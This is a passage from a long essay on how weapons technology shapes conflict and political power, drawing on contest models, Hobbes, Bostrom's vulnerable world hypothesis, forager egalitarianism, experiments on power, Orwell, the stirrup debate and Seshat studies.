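The choice of formula also affects what happens when everybody gets better weapons. Suppose one side has 20 units of force and the other 10, and a new technology makes every unit ten times as effective. The ratio is still 2 to 1, so under the ratio formula, with m at 1, the stronger side's share stays at 67 per cent. Under the difference formula, with k at 0.04, its share rises from 60 per cent to 98 per cent. If every country had a nanofactory, the stronger ones might therefore crush the weaker ones, even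 if all their arsenals grew by the same factor. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, a recent mathematical study of the difference model, sorts the model's outcomes into peace, submission, insurgency and war. It identifies advances in weaponry as an important driver of conflict and, less often, of its resolution.

Neither formula gives the defender any advantage, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a version that does. Suppose the advantage lets a defender keep two thirds of the prize against an equal force. Against a force twice its size, the defender then keeps 50 per cent instead of 33 if m is 1, and 20 per cent instead of 11 if m is 3. Good walls help in both cases, but less than low decisiveness does, since reducing m from 3 to 1 would raise the defender's share from 11 to 33 per cent even without walls.

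These models are theoretical, and nobody can determine the value of m from a weapon's specifications. They are still useful because they separate three effects that people tend to lump together under "more powerful weapons". An invention can change how much force each side has, how decisive an advantage is, or how well a defender can hold out, and these need not change in the same direction.

### An economy run wholly by force

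Suppose that decisiveness is complete, so the stronger party always wins. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models the resulting economy. Everyone is ranked by strength, and everyone knows the ranking. A stronger person can take anything from a weaker one without using up any resources, and nobody forms alliances. Each person can consume only a limited amount. An equilibrium is a distribution of goods in which nobody wants anything that a weaker person has.

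Their simplest example has as many houses as people, and each person can use only one. The strongest takes the house he likes best, the next strongest takes his favorite of the rest, and so on down to the weakest, who gets the last one. No one needs to fight, because everyone knows the stronger person would win.

This outcome is efficient in the economist's sense, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Economists often praise competitive markets for this property. Rubinstein wrote that the paper was partly a rhetorical exercise, meant to show students how little that praise means. An efficient outcome can still leave the weak miserable, whether in a jungle or in a market where they start with nothing.

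When everyone has the same tastes, stronger people own more valuable things. But if the strongest person loves a house that everyone else ranks last, market prices could make him the poorest of all.

Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle is almost the reverse of Hobbes's natural condition. Hobbes's weak man can kill the strong one by plotting or by finding allies, and the model rules out both. It is a fair model of a society whose rulers have become invulnerable, and a reasonable one of a society in which a single group controls all the machines. How much the weak get in such a society depends on how much the strong want. Piccione and Rubinstein admit that without a limit on consumption, the strongest person takes everything. They defend the limit for food and shelter but agree that people's desire for wealth is probably unbounded. A ruler who wanted land for its own sake, or for status, might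 leave very little for everyone else.

In an economy run by force, production causes more trouble than distribution. Piccione noted that it is unclear how firms could operate where nobody owns anything. He also noted that a strong person may choose a wasteful way of making what he wants, since he has no reason to care what the weak lose. The weak also need some reason to plant, as Hobbes's ruined fields illustrate. If machines did the planting, running an economy by force would lose one of its main disadvantages.

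### When one person could kill thousands

The equals in Hobbes's state of nature could kill each other only one or a few at a time. In a modern version of his argument, cheap technology lets individuals kill on a huge scale. Torres, in *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready*, uses the political scientist Daniel Deudney's word "omniviolence" for a world in which small groups or lone attackers can do this with biological weapons, drones or nanotechnology. Torres thinks omniviolence would undercut the state, because citizens lose their main reason to obey a government that can't protect them. Hobbes also said, in chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them.

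The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a different conclusion in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His best-known example is "easy nukes". Atom bombs happen to be hard to build because they need scarce materials and large industrial plants. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one in a kitchen from glass, metal and a battery.

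If eight billion people could each destroy a city and only one in ten million wanted to, there would be 800 attackers. Ordinary law works largely by punishing people afterwards, which would not deter those of the 800 who were willing to die. To prevent every attack, a state would have to know what everybody was doing. Bostrom described a possible system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to anything suspicious. He also thought that some vulnerabilities, such as a strong incentive for states to strike first, would call for effective global government.

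Bostrom argued that if such a technology appears, and people can neither withhold it nor defend against it, civilisation will probably survive only if it leaves its present half-anarchic state. He didn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he warned that surveillance and world government could themselves help a tyranny. His argument follows Hobbes's reasoning, with much worse consequences for failure, and has some of the same gaps.

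The conditions are demanding because a weapon has to be cheap, hugely destructive, hard to restrict and hard to defend against, all at once. Nuclear bombs are destructive but expensive, while rifles are cheap but far less destructive. Torres also grants that defence may outpace offence. The history of weapons so far doesn't show that a weapon meeting every condition is coming, though one may well appear.

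Repeated dealings often keep the peace among equals, but they would help less if anyone could kill anyone. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which Powell and Stringham describe, programs met each other over 200 rounds and could cooperate or cheat in each. The winner, tit for tat, cooperated until the other side cheated, then cheated in return. But a victim can retaliate only if it survives the first betrayal. Yudkowsky fears that the first user of force might leave nobody to retaliate, so on this point the modern argument is stronger than Hobbes's.

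The people who run a total surveillance system would have the same access to dangerous technology as everyone else, and much more power, so someone would need to watch them too. The modern argument shows that frightened people might accept such a system, and perhaps that they would be right to, but it doesn't show that they would be safe under it.

### Revolt, and better shields

In "What Price Freedom?", the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas worried that people would lose any right to revolt. Surveillance good enough to catch every would-be mass murderer would also catch every conspirator against a tyrant, because plots look much the same whatever their purpose. In chapter 13, Hobbes argues that the weak are equal to the strong because they can kill by "secret machination". Bostrom's cameras would make that secrecy impossible.

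Hobbes thought subjects had no right to revolt, so the loss of one would not have troubled him much. But he did allow a man to resist anyone who came to kill him, including the sovereign, and that right would be worthless under total surveillance and an automated police force. In practice, a sovereign in Hobbes's time could also fall if he failed badly enough. People who accepted the modern system for protection might be unable to end it, even after the danger that justified it had passed. That seems a decisive reason not to make such a system permanent, though not a decisive reason against every temporary use of it.

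Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a way to avoid the choice. In "My techno-optimism" (2023), he argued that people should speed up technologies that favour defence, especially those that work without a central authority. He called this d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. His examples included vaccines, better air filtering and secure software. One of his historical models was Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped its people govern themselves.

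In terms of the models, Buterin wants to give defenders an advantage and make conflict less decisive, so that equals can live without a ruler. This is an attractive answer to Hobbes because it challenges the premise that people without a common ruler are easy to attack. Whether it will work depends on the weapon. A filter that removes viruses from indoor air protects against most airborne diseases, and nobody has to identify the attacker. It is hard to think of a household device that would give similar protection against an atom bomb.

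Buterin partly accepted this worry in "d/acc: one year later" (January 2025), where he conceded that defences might not arrive in time to deal with very capable AI. As a fallback, he described chips that would let large AI computers keep running only if several international bodies signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover all the machines or none, so that nobody could use it to favour a friend. This is still a central switch, but a much narrower one than a camera around every neck. In "Balance of power" (December 2025), he argued for deliberately spreading technology so that no government or company gets too far ahead, and for using defensive technology to make a world of many powers safer.

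The castle was a defensive technology that kept force divided in medieval Europe. Desierto and Koyama (2026), in *Castles*, describe a feudal order maintained not by a state but by a coalition of the king and his barons, each with his own wealth and soldiers. A baron's castle was his most important resource. Desierto and Koyama argue that private castles were part of how this order worked, although historians have often taken them as a sign of a weak state.

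But a castle protected its baron much better than it protected the peasants outside. Konrad and Skaperdas modelled the sale of protection and found that it typically ends with competing lords, who can use up all the gains from protection and leave people as badly off as they would be without a state, or worse. Buterin's defensive technologies would have to be cheap enough for ordinary people to afford.

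## Weapons and dominance in human evolution

Hobbes thought that even the weakest person could kill the strongest. This is hardly true of other apes, and several anthropologists think it became true of humans only because of weapons. They argue that spears and arrows spread coercive power so widely that, for most of our past, nobody could bully a group for long without being killed.

### Strong apes and armed hunters

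A male chimpanzee gains rank through strength and the right allies, and high rank gets him more food and mates. *Zoon politikon* (Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm, 2019), an update of a 2015 paper by the same authors, describes "leveling" coalitions, in which lower-ranking males combine to stop the top male from taking too much, without changing the ranking. But apes have difficulty killing each other. Three or four males have attacked another for twenty minutes without killing him, and a chimpanzee attacked in its sleep wakes up and fights. Larger groups do sometimes kill a high-ranking male, but nobody has recorded a non-human primate using a weapon to injure or kill one of its own species.

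Foragers, people who live by hunting and gathering, all have hunting weapons. The anthropologist James Woodburn did fieldwork among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who hunt with bows and poisoned arrows, and compared them with other foragers in "Egalitarian Societies" (1982). He saw that nobody could guard against an ambush with such weapons. In a passage that Gintis and colleagues quote, he wrote that all men, however weak or cowardly, had "the means to kill secretly anyone perceived as a threat". Trying to dominate others is dangerous even for a big man, because he has to walk through the bush alone. The threat works without much bloodshed, and it doesn't require the others to agree on a plan, because one frightened man can carry out an ambush himself.

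Groups can also act together. In *The !Kung San* (1979), the anthropologist Richard Lee described how a community in the Kalahari executed a repeat killer called /Twi. One man ambushed him and shot him with a poisoned arrow. As he was dying, /Twi stabbed a woman in the face and shot her husband. The men then shot arrows at him until he looked "like a porcupine". After he died, the women joined the men in stabbing his body with spears, so that everyone shared the responsibility.

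Christopher Boehm, in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), called this kind of politics a "reverse dominance hierarchy". The rank and file would each like power, but they dislike submitting to someone else even more, so together they dominate anyone who tries to rise above them. They usually begin with gossip and warnings. If a man goes on threatening or killing people and ostracism fails, the group chooses someone to kill him, often one of his own close relatives, which presumably makes a feud less likely.

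For his evidence, Boehm found 339 detailed studies of foragers, picked out 150 societies that he thought resembled those of the late Ice Age, and coded fifty of these at first and later sixty-five. He found the same pattern around the world. But he left out foragers who accumulated wealth, who are the most likely to have chiefs, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

The biologist Paul Bingham wanted to know how groups could afford to punish anyone. In "Human Uniqueness" (1999), he argued that people are so good at throwing and clubbing that punishment became cheap for them. Simple arithmetic shows why throwing helps. Suppose n people attack one. If they have only hands and teeth, two or three can reach him and the rest have to wait. If they throw stones, all n can hit him at once, so the fight lasts about 1/n as long. He can strike at only one of them at a time, so each attacker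 is his target for 1/n of the fight. Each attacker's risk, compared with a duel, is therefore about

(1/n) × (1/n) = 1/n²

Each of ten people throwing weapons together faces about a hundredth of the risk that a lone challenger would. The engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a similar relation for gunfire around the time of the First World War. Real fights are messier. /Twi, for example, stabbed a woman and also harmed her husband.

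This arithmetic favours the larger group, which need not be on the side of the weak. A bully with nine armed friends can kill a lone critic with just as little risk. Woodburn's ambusher needs secrecy, whereas Bingham's throwers need to agree on a target. A ruler who could prevent only secrecy or only agreement would still be exposed to the other kind of attack.

### Bones, spears and monkeys

Gintis and colleagues argue that weapons and mutual dependence together made it hard to lead by force. Taking meat from big animals required cooperation, and people who carried it back to a fire needed rules for sharing it. Even the best hunter might fall ill, so everyone relied on the others. Weapons made bullying dangerous in such a group, so leaders had to persuade people. In this theory, the need to persuade favoured good talkers and planners and helped to enlarge the human brain.

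Much of this is inferred from scanty evidence, because behaviour doesn't fossilise and archaeologists have skeletal remains of only about 500 individuals from our hominin past (hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the other apes). Anatomical evidence suggests that *Homo erectus* could throw accurately overhead. Excavators at Schöningen in Germany found ancient wooden spears that were well balanced for throwing, but older stone tools show no sign of being useful as hunting weapons. Poison probably came much later. According to World Archaeology's *Technological evolution* (2026), people were using poison-coated arrows 60,000 years ago. A weak man's access to poisoned arrows therefore can't explain anything that happened a million years earlier, though he might have been able to kill a stronger man by spearing him in his sleep.

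Comparing species gives better support. Kristen Hawkes points out in *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies* that all the great apes have male dominance hierarchies, even though they have no wealth. The common explanation of forager equality, that people who carry everything they own can't get rich, is therefore not enough, and something besides poverty must have changed in humans.

Gintis and colleagues also say that it would count against their theory to find a primate that lives in large mixed groups and has no weapons, but whose weaker members still stop the strong from dominating. They think no such primate exists, though muriquis, a kind of Brazilian monkey, come close, since the males hardly compete for mates. Gintis and colleagues attribute this to the females' unpredictable ovulation, which leaves a dominant male with little to monopolise. That explanation is plausible,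 but it means that equality can have causes unrelated to weapons.

### Did early people live like the Hadza?

The standard picture of early humans living in small, mobile, equal bands took shape at a 1966 conference called Man the Hunter, according to The Conversation's *The origins of human society are more complex than we thought*. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, call it the nomadic-egalitarian model and want to replace it. Farmers have pushed many recent foragers onto poor land and now trade with them, so these groups may be a bad guide to how foragers lived when they had the best land to themselves. On rich coasts and rivers, foragers often settled down and stored food, and some had nobles and slaves. Ice Age people may have lived in such places too, but most of the likely sites are now under the sea.

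McCall and Widerquist (2015), in *The Evolution of Equality*, make the related complaint that earlier scholars saw strong equality among modern foragers and assumed it must have been innate in our early ancestors. The ethnographic record is mixed. Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, began by searching a large database for passages about rank among hunter-gatherers worldwide. They narrowed the search to Africa only after coding 400 paragraphs, which had more about hierarchy than about equality.

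The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow objected that such theories leave out political choice. *Farewell to the 'childhood of man'* (Wengrow and Graeber 2015) argues that Ice Age foragers deliberately alternated between hierarchy and equality, probably with the seasons. One more recent society they cite as a parallel is the Cheyenne, who appointed police with the power to whip offenders during the great buffalo hunts and disbanded them afterwards. A purely technological theory has trouble explaining this change, because the Cheyenne had the same weapons all year. The Cheyenne case is weaker evidence about the Ice Age, for which Wengrow and Graeber have to rely on finds such as rich burials, which several kinds of society might have left.

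Armed hierarchies are not rare among foragers, so lethal weapons are not enough to produce equality. Chiefs on the Pacific Northwest coast of America lived among men with bows and spears. The Hadza share their territory with the Datoga, cattle herders who also carry spears. Yet Thomson and colleagues describe Datoga household elders who sit on councils, leave physical work to others, and pass wealth and office to their sons.

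The anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes (2020) examined Woodburn's idea directly in *Egalitarianism and democratized access to lethal weaponry*, calling it "a neglected approach". The chapter, published in *Social inequality before farming?* (edited by Moreau, 2020), maps where people used hand spears, spearthrowers and blowdarts. It also compares the difference in body weight between males and females across apes and fossil hominins. Larger males need more food, and their size is worth this mainly where brute strength wins fights, so a smaller difference could mean that weapons had made strength less useful. It could equally mean that males competed less for some other reason. The maps are limited because nearly every known forager people had something that could kill, if only a club, so there are hardly any unarmed societies for comparison.

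In their African study, Thomson, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues coded 666 paragraphs about the Hadza, the San, the Mbuti of the Congo and the Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania. They found six kinds of practice that kept people equal: moving away, open access to resources, sharing, leaders without authority, decisions by consensus, and social pressure. They first treated weapons as a separate theme but later included them under social pressure. Weapons mattered mainly for the Hadza, while the Mbuti and San relied more on ridicule, criticism and the threat of exile.

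Being able to move away may help keep people equal as much as having weapons does. Moving away comes up in 48 per cent of the usable ethnographic paragraphs on the Hadza but only 5 per cent of those on the Okiek, who inherit rights to honey and have fewer ways of keeping people equal. These percentages are rough, since there were only 33 usable paragraphs on the Hadza, and ethnographers are more likely to record a striking custom than its absence.

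Even among the Hadza, the balance of fear is mostly between men, who alone control the bows and poisoned arrows. *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, Meliou and Ramoglou's reply to more recent work by Stibbard-Hawkes, argues more generally that conditions favourable to equality don't give everyone the same opportunities. Weapons probably helped to end the rule of the strongest male, as the comparison with apes suggests, but they can't keep a society equal on their own.

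### What people want when nobody can hit back

Gintis and colleagues think that even a ruler with no retaliation to fear would have a reason to dominate people, because humans seek dominance whenever the drawbacks aren't too great. They think humans also readily combine against anyone who gets it, but warn against mistaking this hatred of being dominated for a love of equal outcomes.

*Egalitarianism is not Equality* (Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, 2025) likewise attributes much of forager equality to self-interest, as people protect their own status, autonomy and access to resources. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer 'Egalitarianism' Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) describes how Stibbard-Hawkes and others tested this among the Hadza with a game about dividing food. In the usual version, players can only give, and hunter-gatherers often give less than Americans or Europeans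 do. This version also let players take. Of those who started with more than their partner, 40.9 per cent shared and 30 per cent took still more. Of those who started with less, 58.8 per cent took, often more than they needed to draw level. The result was roughly equal overall only when players started with less, and the most common choice was to take everything. In ordinary life, neighbours loudly demand a share from a Hadza who has a lot of meat.

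In his 2008 essay "Why Does Power Corrupt?", Yudkowsky argued that men who used power to get more wives, and more meat for their children, left more descendants. Nobody would give power to a man who announced such plans, and people are imperfect liars. Natural selection may therefore have produced people who sincerely believe that the old leaders are corrupt and that they themselves would do better, but who behave the same way after replacing them. If so, a revolutionary's sincerity is poor evidence of how he will rule.

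Yudkowsky acknowledged that readers might call this a just-so story. The least certain part is the claim that gaining power makes people more selfish, because more ordinary explanations fit the same history. People may be just as selfish before they gain power but have fewer opportunities to act on it, and selfish people may try harder to gain power. If Boehm is right, bands also killed men who abused power, which should have favoured self-control, and Boehm thought this was partly how humans acquired a conscience. But self-control that evolved as protection against angry neighbours might not last once those neighbours can no longer do any harm.

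### Experiments on power

The Stanford prison experiment, the best-known experiment on power, is a poor guide to human dominance. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo made some students guards and others prisoners in a mock prison, and stopped after six days because the guards had become cruel. Thibault Le Texier (2019) found in the archives that the experimenters had told the guards what sort of regime they wanted. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (2006) set up another mock prison, filmed by the BBC, in which the guards were uneasy about using their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

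Many later studies only asked people to remember having power. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) had students write about a time they had power over others and then draw a capital E on their own foreheads. These students were nearly three times as likely as those who wrote about being in someone else's power to draw the E so that it looked backwards to other people. Galinsky and colleagues took this and other results as evidence that power makes people worse at seeing things from another's point of view. But when Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated one of the article's experiments, as part of a project testing ten published findings with students from about twenty universities, they found almost no effect. Studies of remembered everyday power, such as supervising others in a summer job, also may not show how commanding an army affects people.

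Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) gave leaders actual power over the pay of everyone in their group. Leaders could choose options that raised their own pay while reducing the group's total. In an experiment with 478 participants, they did this more when they had more followers and when the rules gave them more discretion. In a second experiment, people who had scored as more honest behaved better at first, but having power eventually corrupted them too.

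The effect of retaliation is clearer in two simpler games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Gintis and colleagues report that most proposers offer between 40 and 50 per cent, and that responders often reject offers below 25 per cent. The dictator game is the same except that the other player can't refuse. Christoph Engel (2011) pooled results from many dictator games and found that players gave away 28 per cent on average, and that 36 per cent of players gave nothing.

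Researchers have run both games often enough to leave little doubt that people are less generous to someone who can't retaliate, though most still give something. Some of them may give in order to look generous. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) arranged a dictator game so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what, about two thirds of the players gave nothing. All these games involve small sums and strangers, so we can learn little from them about how someone would treat a conquered population.

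### Prestige and norms

People have evolved motives besides the wish to dominate. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White (2001) argued that humans can gain status through prestige as well as dominance, when others freely defer to someone they want to learn from. Such a person has reason to be generous, since his admirers can leave. People also internalise norms, so they follow a rule because breaking it would feel wrong.

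Gintis and colleagues describe a study of fifteen small-scale societies that provides some evidence of this. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, players rejected only one of 70 ultimatum offers, so proposers could safely have offered almost nothing, yet they offered 27.5 per cent of the stake on average. In the whaling village of Lamalera in Indonesia, where large crews divide their catch by strict rules, proposers offered 58 per cent. People generally played in ways that resembled their daily customs, even though nobody would punish them for doing otherwise.

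These motives could restrain a powerful ruler, but not reliably. He may care about the admiration of only a handful of generals, and norms can require obedience as well as sharing. People can also get ahead by intimidation. When Joey Cheng and colleagues (2013) gave small groups of students a problem to solve together, members who intimidated the others gained influence, just as respected members did. A secure ruler might be kind, but his subjects would depend on his character, and the people who compete hardest for such a position are unlikely to be the gentlest.

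### From a camp to a state

A Hadza camp has at most about a hundred people, and often far fewer. A bully there has no guards and sleeps within bow range of the people he has angered. His neighbours have the same weapons as he does, and anyone who is tired of him can join another camp. A king can sleep behind walls and pay guards, and his subjects can't easily leave because they would lose their fields.

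Gintis and colleagues attribute the return of hierarchy to wealth. Someone with stored food or other property can pay allies and guards to stop subordinates from killing him, and domination is worthwhile as long as it brings in more than the allies and guards cost. Hierarchy returned even though weapons had not become scarcer. States with a monopoly of force appeared only after about a thousand years of settled agriculture.

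Large societies also have different ways of making rules. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016) argue in *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies* that people's ability to negotiate institutions was a key driver of the move from small groups to large ones. If so, a state differs from a forager camp in more than size. Thomson and colleagues likewise caution that what keeps small forager groups equal may not work in much larger societies.

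Bands are still good evidence against the idea that human nature makes rulers inevitable. People who wanted power as much as anyone have lived without chiefs and kept each other in check. But bands don't show how far freedom in a modern state depends on the ruled being able to kill their rulers. Fear of being killed is not usually why a president leaves office after losing an election. Making leaders invulnerable would remove the check that mattered among the Hadza, but might leave a democracy's other checks in place.

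Gintis and colleagues thought that perhaps the greatest threat to democracy would be robots that could replace foot soldiers in war and crowd control. The main obstacle they saw was that robots could not store enough energy. Their worry fits their theory that domination is worthwhile only when it brings in more than the guards cost, since robots might make guards much cheaper.

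## Cheap weapons, costly weapons and who rules

A Hadza man can make the arrow that protects him from a bully. The novelist George Orwell applied a similar idea to whole civilisations in his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*. He argued that despotism is likely when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers "inherently tyrannical" weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades "inherently democratic" ones. He expected exceptions, and he added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

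Two months after Hiroshima, Orwell wrote that only three or four countries had the industry to build an atomic bomb, contrary to a rumour that a lone lunatic in a laboratory would soon be able to blow up civilisation. He therefore expected two or three super-states that would agree never to bomb each other, and he thought subject peoples would have less hope of revolt than ever. If the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, he thought, it might have brought back barbarism or ended the centralised police state.

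Orwell was roughly right about the super-states but wrong about the subject peoples. Within thirty years nearly all of Europe's colonies were independent. France tested its first atom bomb in the Algerian desert in 1960, while it was fighting Algerian rebels, and gave Algeria up two years later. A government can't rule a city it has destroyed, so the bomb was of little use against riflemen who lived among the people France wanted to govern. Orwell's rule leaves out that the dominant weapon depends on what the fighting is for.

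### Price, skill, manufacture and defence

A weapon that is cheap to make can be hard to learn. A longbow was a stave of yew and a string, but a good archer needed years of practice, and English kings ordered men to shoot on holidays. A crossbow cost more and shot more slowly, but a townsman could learn to use it quickly. Orwell admitted that the breech-loading rifle was fairly complex, but he still counted it as democratic because scores of countries made it and smugglers could carry it anywhere. His argument is reasonable, but people who can't make their own weapons depend on whoever sells them.

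Whether a weapon can be countered matters as much as its price. A peasant gains little from a cheap arrow if a lord's plate armour stops it.

| Weapon | Cost per fighter | Training | Who could make it | Common answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War chariot | Very high | Years | Palace workshops | Javelins, later cavalry |
| Longbow | Low | Years | Village craftsmen | Plate armour, later guns |
| Flintlock musket | Moderate | Weeks | Gunsmiths in many towns | Drilled troops with cannon |
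| Kalashnikov rifle | Low | Days | Factories in many countries | Armour and aircraft |
| Small attack drone | Low | Weeks | Small workshops with imported parts | Jamming, nets, other drones |

Rulers also have some choice about which weapons their subjects learn to use. France and Scotland kept to the crossbow long after English longbowmen had beaten them. The economists Douglas Allen and Peter Leeson argued in 2015 that longbows worked only if a king let a large part of the population train with them, and that French and Scottish kings feared rebellion too much to allow it. If they are right, cheap weapons may be a result of political peace as well as a cause of liberty, because a secure government can risk letting its people have them.

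### Bronze, iron and Greek oarsmen

The Bronze Age fits the rule well. Bronze required tin, which was rare and often came from far away. Chariot warfare also required trained horses, skilled joiners and powerful composite bows. Only palaces could bring all this together, so few people could fight in the way that mattered, and kings ruled. At Knossos in Crete, officials kept count of chariots and their parts on clay tablets.

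Iron ore is far more common than the copper and tin used to make bronze. The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe argued in the 1940s that cheap iron had made farming, industry and warfare more democratic. Some Greek cities seem to support his argument. The hoplite, a heavy infantryman with a spear and a large shield, bought his own equipment, and an Athenian decree from around 500 BC required certain settlers to have arms worth 30 drachmas. A reasonably prosperous farmer could afford that. Aristotle thought that land suited to cavalry favoured a narrow oligarchy. He associated hoplites with a somewhat broader oligarchy, and light infantry and navies with democracy.

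But the Spartans were the most famous hoplites, and they used their spears to keep a much larger population of helots in serfdom. When only one class has cheap weapons, the weapons spread coercive power within that class and may make things worse for everyone below it.

Athens's warship, the trireme, fits Orwell's argument less well, because it suggests that an expensive weapon can strengthen ordinary people if it needs enough of them. Only a state or a very rich man could equip a trireme, but each one needed about 170 rowers, many of them poor citizens. An Athenian critic of democracy in the fifth century BC, known as the Old Oligarch, conceded that the poor deserved their large share of power because they rowed the ships.

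Even this explanation has limits. Athens became a democracy around 508 BC and built its great fleet about 25 years later. Carthage had a large navy but no such democracy. Some Athenian rowers were foreigners and slaves, and rowing did not earn them the vote. Citizens made up only about 10 to 20 per cent of the city's residents.

### The stirrup

The stirrup is the most disputed case. In 1887 the German historian Heinrich Brunner suggested that feudalism grew out of the Franks' adoption of mounted shock combat, in which a rider charges with a lance held tight under his arm. Lynn White Jr. added the stirrup to this theory in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962). In his account, stirrups braced the rider so that the whole weight of the horse went into the blow. White estimated that equipping one such warrior cost about as much as twenty oxen, or the plough teams of at least ten peasant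 families. To meet this expense, he argued, the Frankish leader Charles Martel took land from the Church and gave it to men who would serve him on horseback, and their descendants became Europe's ruling class.

The stirrup was cheap, but on White's theory it favoured an aristocracy because it made very expensive horses, armour and training worth having. Anyone applying Orwell's rule therefore has to count the cost of the whole way of fighting, not just the new part.

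Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked White's book in a joint review in 1963, in which Sawyer wrote about the stirrup and Hilton about the plough. They accused White of technical determinism, the belief that machines determine the form of society. This was a little unfair, since White had written that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". But his argument also had factual problems. The Chinese had stirrups centuries before the Franks and did not develop the same institutions. Stirrups are rare in Frankish graves of Martel's time, and Bernard Bachrach argued in 1970 that Martel had relied mostly on infantry.

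KPU's *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, a university textbook chapter, quotes White's line that the early Middle Ages made the mounted warrior "the master of Europe" and judges the passage fundamentally untrue. Gans (2002), in *The great stirrup controversy*, concludes that stirrups did not cause feudalism and were convenient but not necessary for mounted shock combat. According to KPU's *Sources & Suggestions for Further Research*, Kelly DeVries surveyed the debate in 1992 and found that nobody had rebutted Bachrach or another critic, Donald Bullough. White's causal chain has not held up, but the more modest idea that armoured cavalry favoured people who could afford it doesn't depend on stirrups and remains plausible.

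### Iron and cavalry in the Seshat database

Anyone can support a theory about weapons by choosing examples that fit it. A group led by Peter Turchin has tried to avoid this problem with Seshat, a database that codes what historians and archaeologists know about past societies.

In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) asked what makes military technology advance. They studied 373 societies from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution, in 35 areas around the world, each roughly 100 kilometres square. For each century, they recorded which of 46 technologies a society used, including metals, projectiles, armour, transport animals and fortifications, and combined these into one score. They looked for conditions in one century that predicted the score in the next.

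The best predictors included the society's existing technology, the size of the world's population, closeness to the Silk Roads, and the spread of iron and cavalry. The state's size and administrative sophistication made no detectable difference. Arabia had no great power at the time, yet by about AD 300 it had adopted much of the military technology used across Eurasia. This is a corrective to Orwell, because it suggests that before industry a small people could often fight with much the same weapons as an empire. That may not hold for battleships and bombers.

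Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues reversed the question in a second study, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), and asked what made states grow. They measured a society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies and how specialised its government was. They tested 17 possible causes, including irrigation, trade, class division, religion, farming and war, in more than 100,000 combinations. The joint spread of iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor of all three measures. Farming and the general level of military technology also helped, while the other theories gained little consistent support.

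In the equation for size, a rise of one unit means a society about ten times as large. Iron and cavalry count one point each, and each point adds 0.16 units over the following century. A society that acquires both therefore gains 0.32 units and ends the century about twice as large as it would otherwise have been (10^0.32 ≈ 2.1). It grows further in later centuries until it approaches a new ceiling.

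Turchin and colleagues sketch a matching history of empires. The first states larger than 100,000 square kilometres appeared after bronze weapons spread, and Egypt passed a million square kilometres in the chariot age. Empires larger than three million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry, and another jump in size followed gunpowder after a similar delay. When Western guns reached Hawaii, the chief Kamehameha soon used them to bring all the islands under his rule.

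Larger states formed after Childe's cheap iron arrived, whereas big states should have broken up if cheap weapons spread power. One reason may be that iron arrived at about the same time as the horse, and the timing suggests to Turchin and colleagues that the horse mattered more. Horses were plentiful among the stateless herders of the steppe, while China had to work hard to get enough. Cheap cavalry made the herders very dangerous, and the farmers next to them formed larger states, partly in defence, as Hobbes would have expected. A weapon can therefore spread force between peoples while concentrating it within each of them.

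Neither study tests Orwell's rule itself, because neither measures freedom. A large state with many ranks could be a tyranny or a federal republic. In the 2021 paper, Turchin and colleagues leave the effects of weapons on equality, oppression and citizens' rights to future work. According to the Complexity Science Hub's description of Turchin's 2025 book *The Great Holocene Transformation*, competition between societies led to oppression and inequality, but also to institutions that promote welfare.

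The statistics also have weaknesses. Turchin and colleagues use the military technology score as a stand-in for the intensity of warfare, so their result may be about war more than weapons. Cavalry was invented once and spread from a single region, so many of the cases are parts of the same episode. Testing whether cavalry came before empires is better than testing only whether they occur together, but something else that spread along the same routes could have produced both.

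Critics have also questioned the database. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reviews their complaints, which include uneven coverage and a tendency to treat correlations as causal mechanisms. The worst case was a 2019 study in *Nature* that used Seshat to argue that complex societies came before moralising gods. *Nature* retracted it in 2021, after Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that most of the relevant data were missing and had been counted as evidence that such gods were absent. The result reversed when the missing data were handled properly.

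Edward Slingerland and colleagues had meanwhile recoded the religious data for twelve societies in China's Yellow River valley and agreed with Seshat in fewer than a third of cases. The Seshat team replied in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born* (2018) that such criticisms misunderstood or misrepresented its methods. The journal issue is dated earlier than the study it defends. Weapons should be easier to code than beliefs, since swords and walls survive in the ground, but the dispute is a good reason not to rely on small differences.

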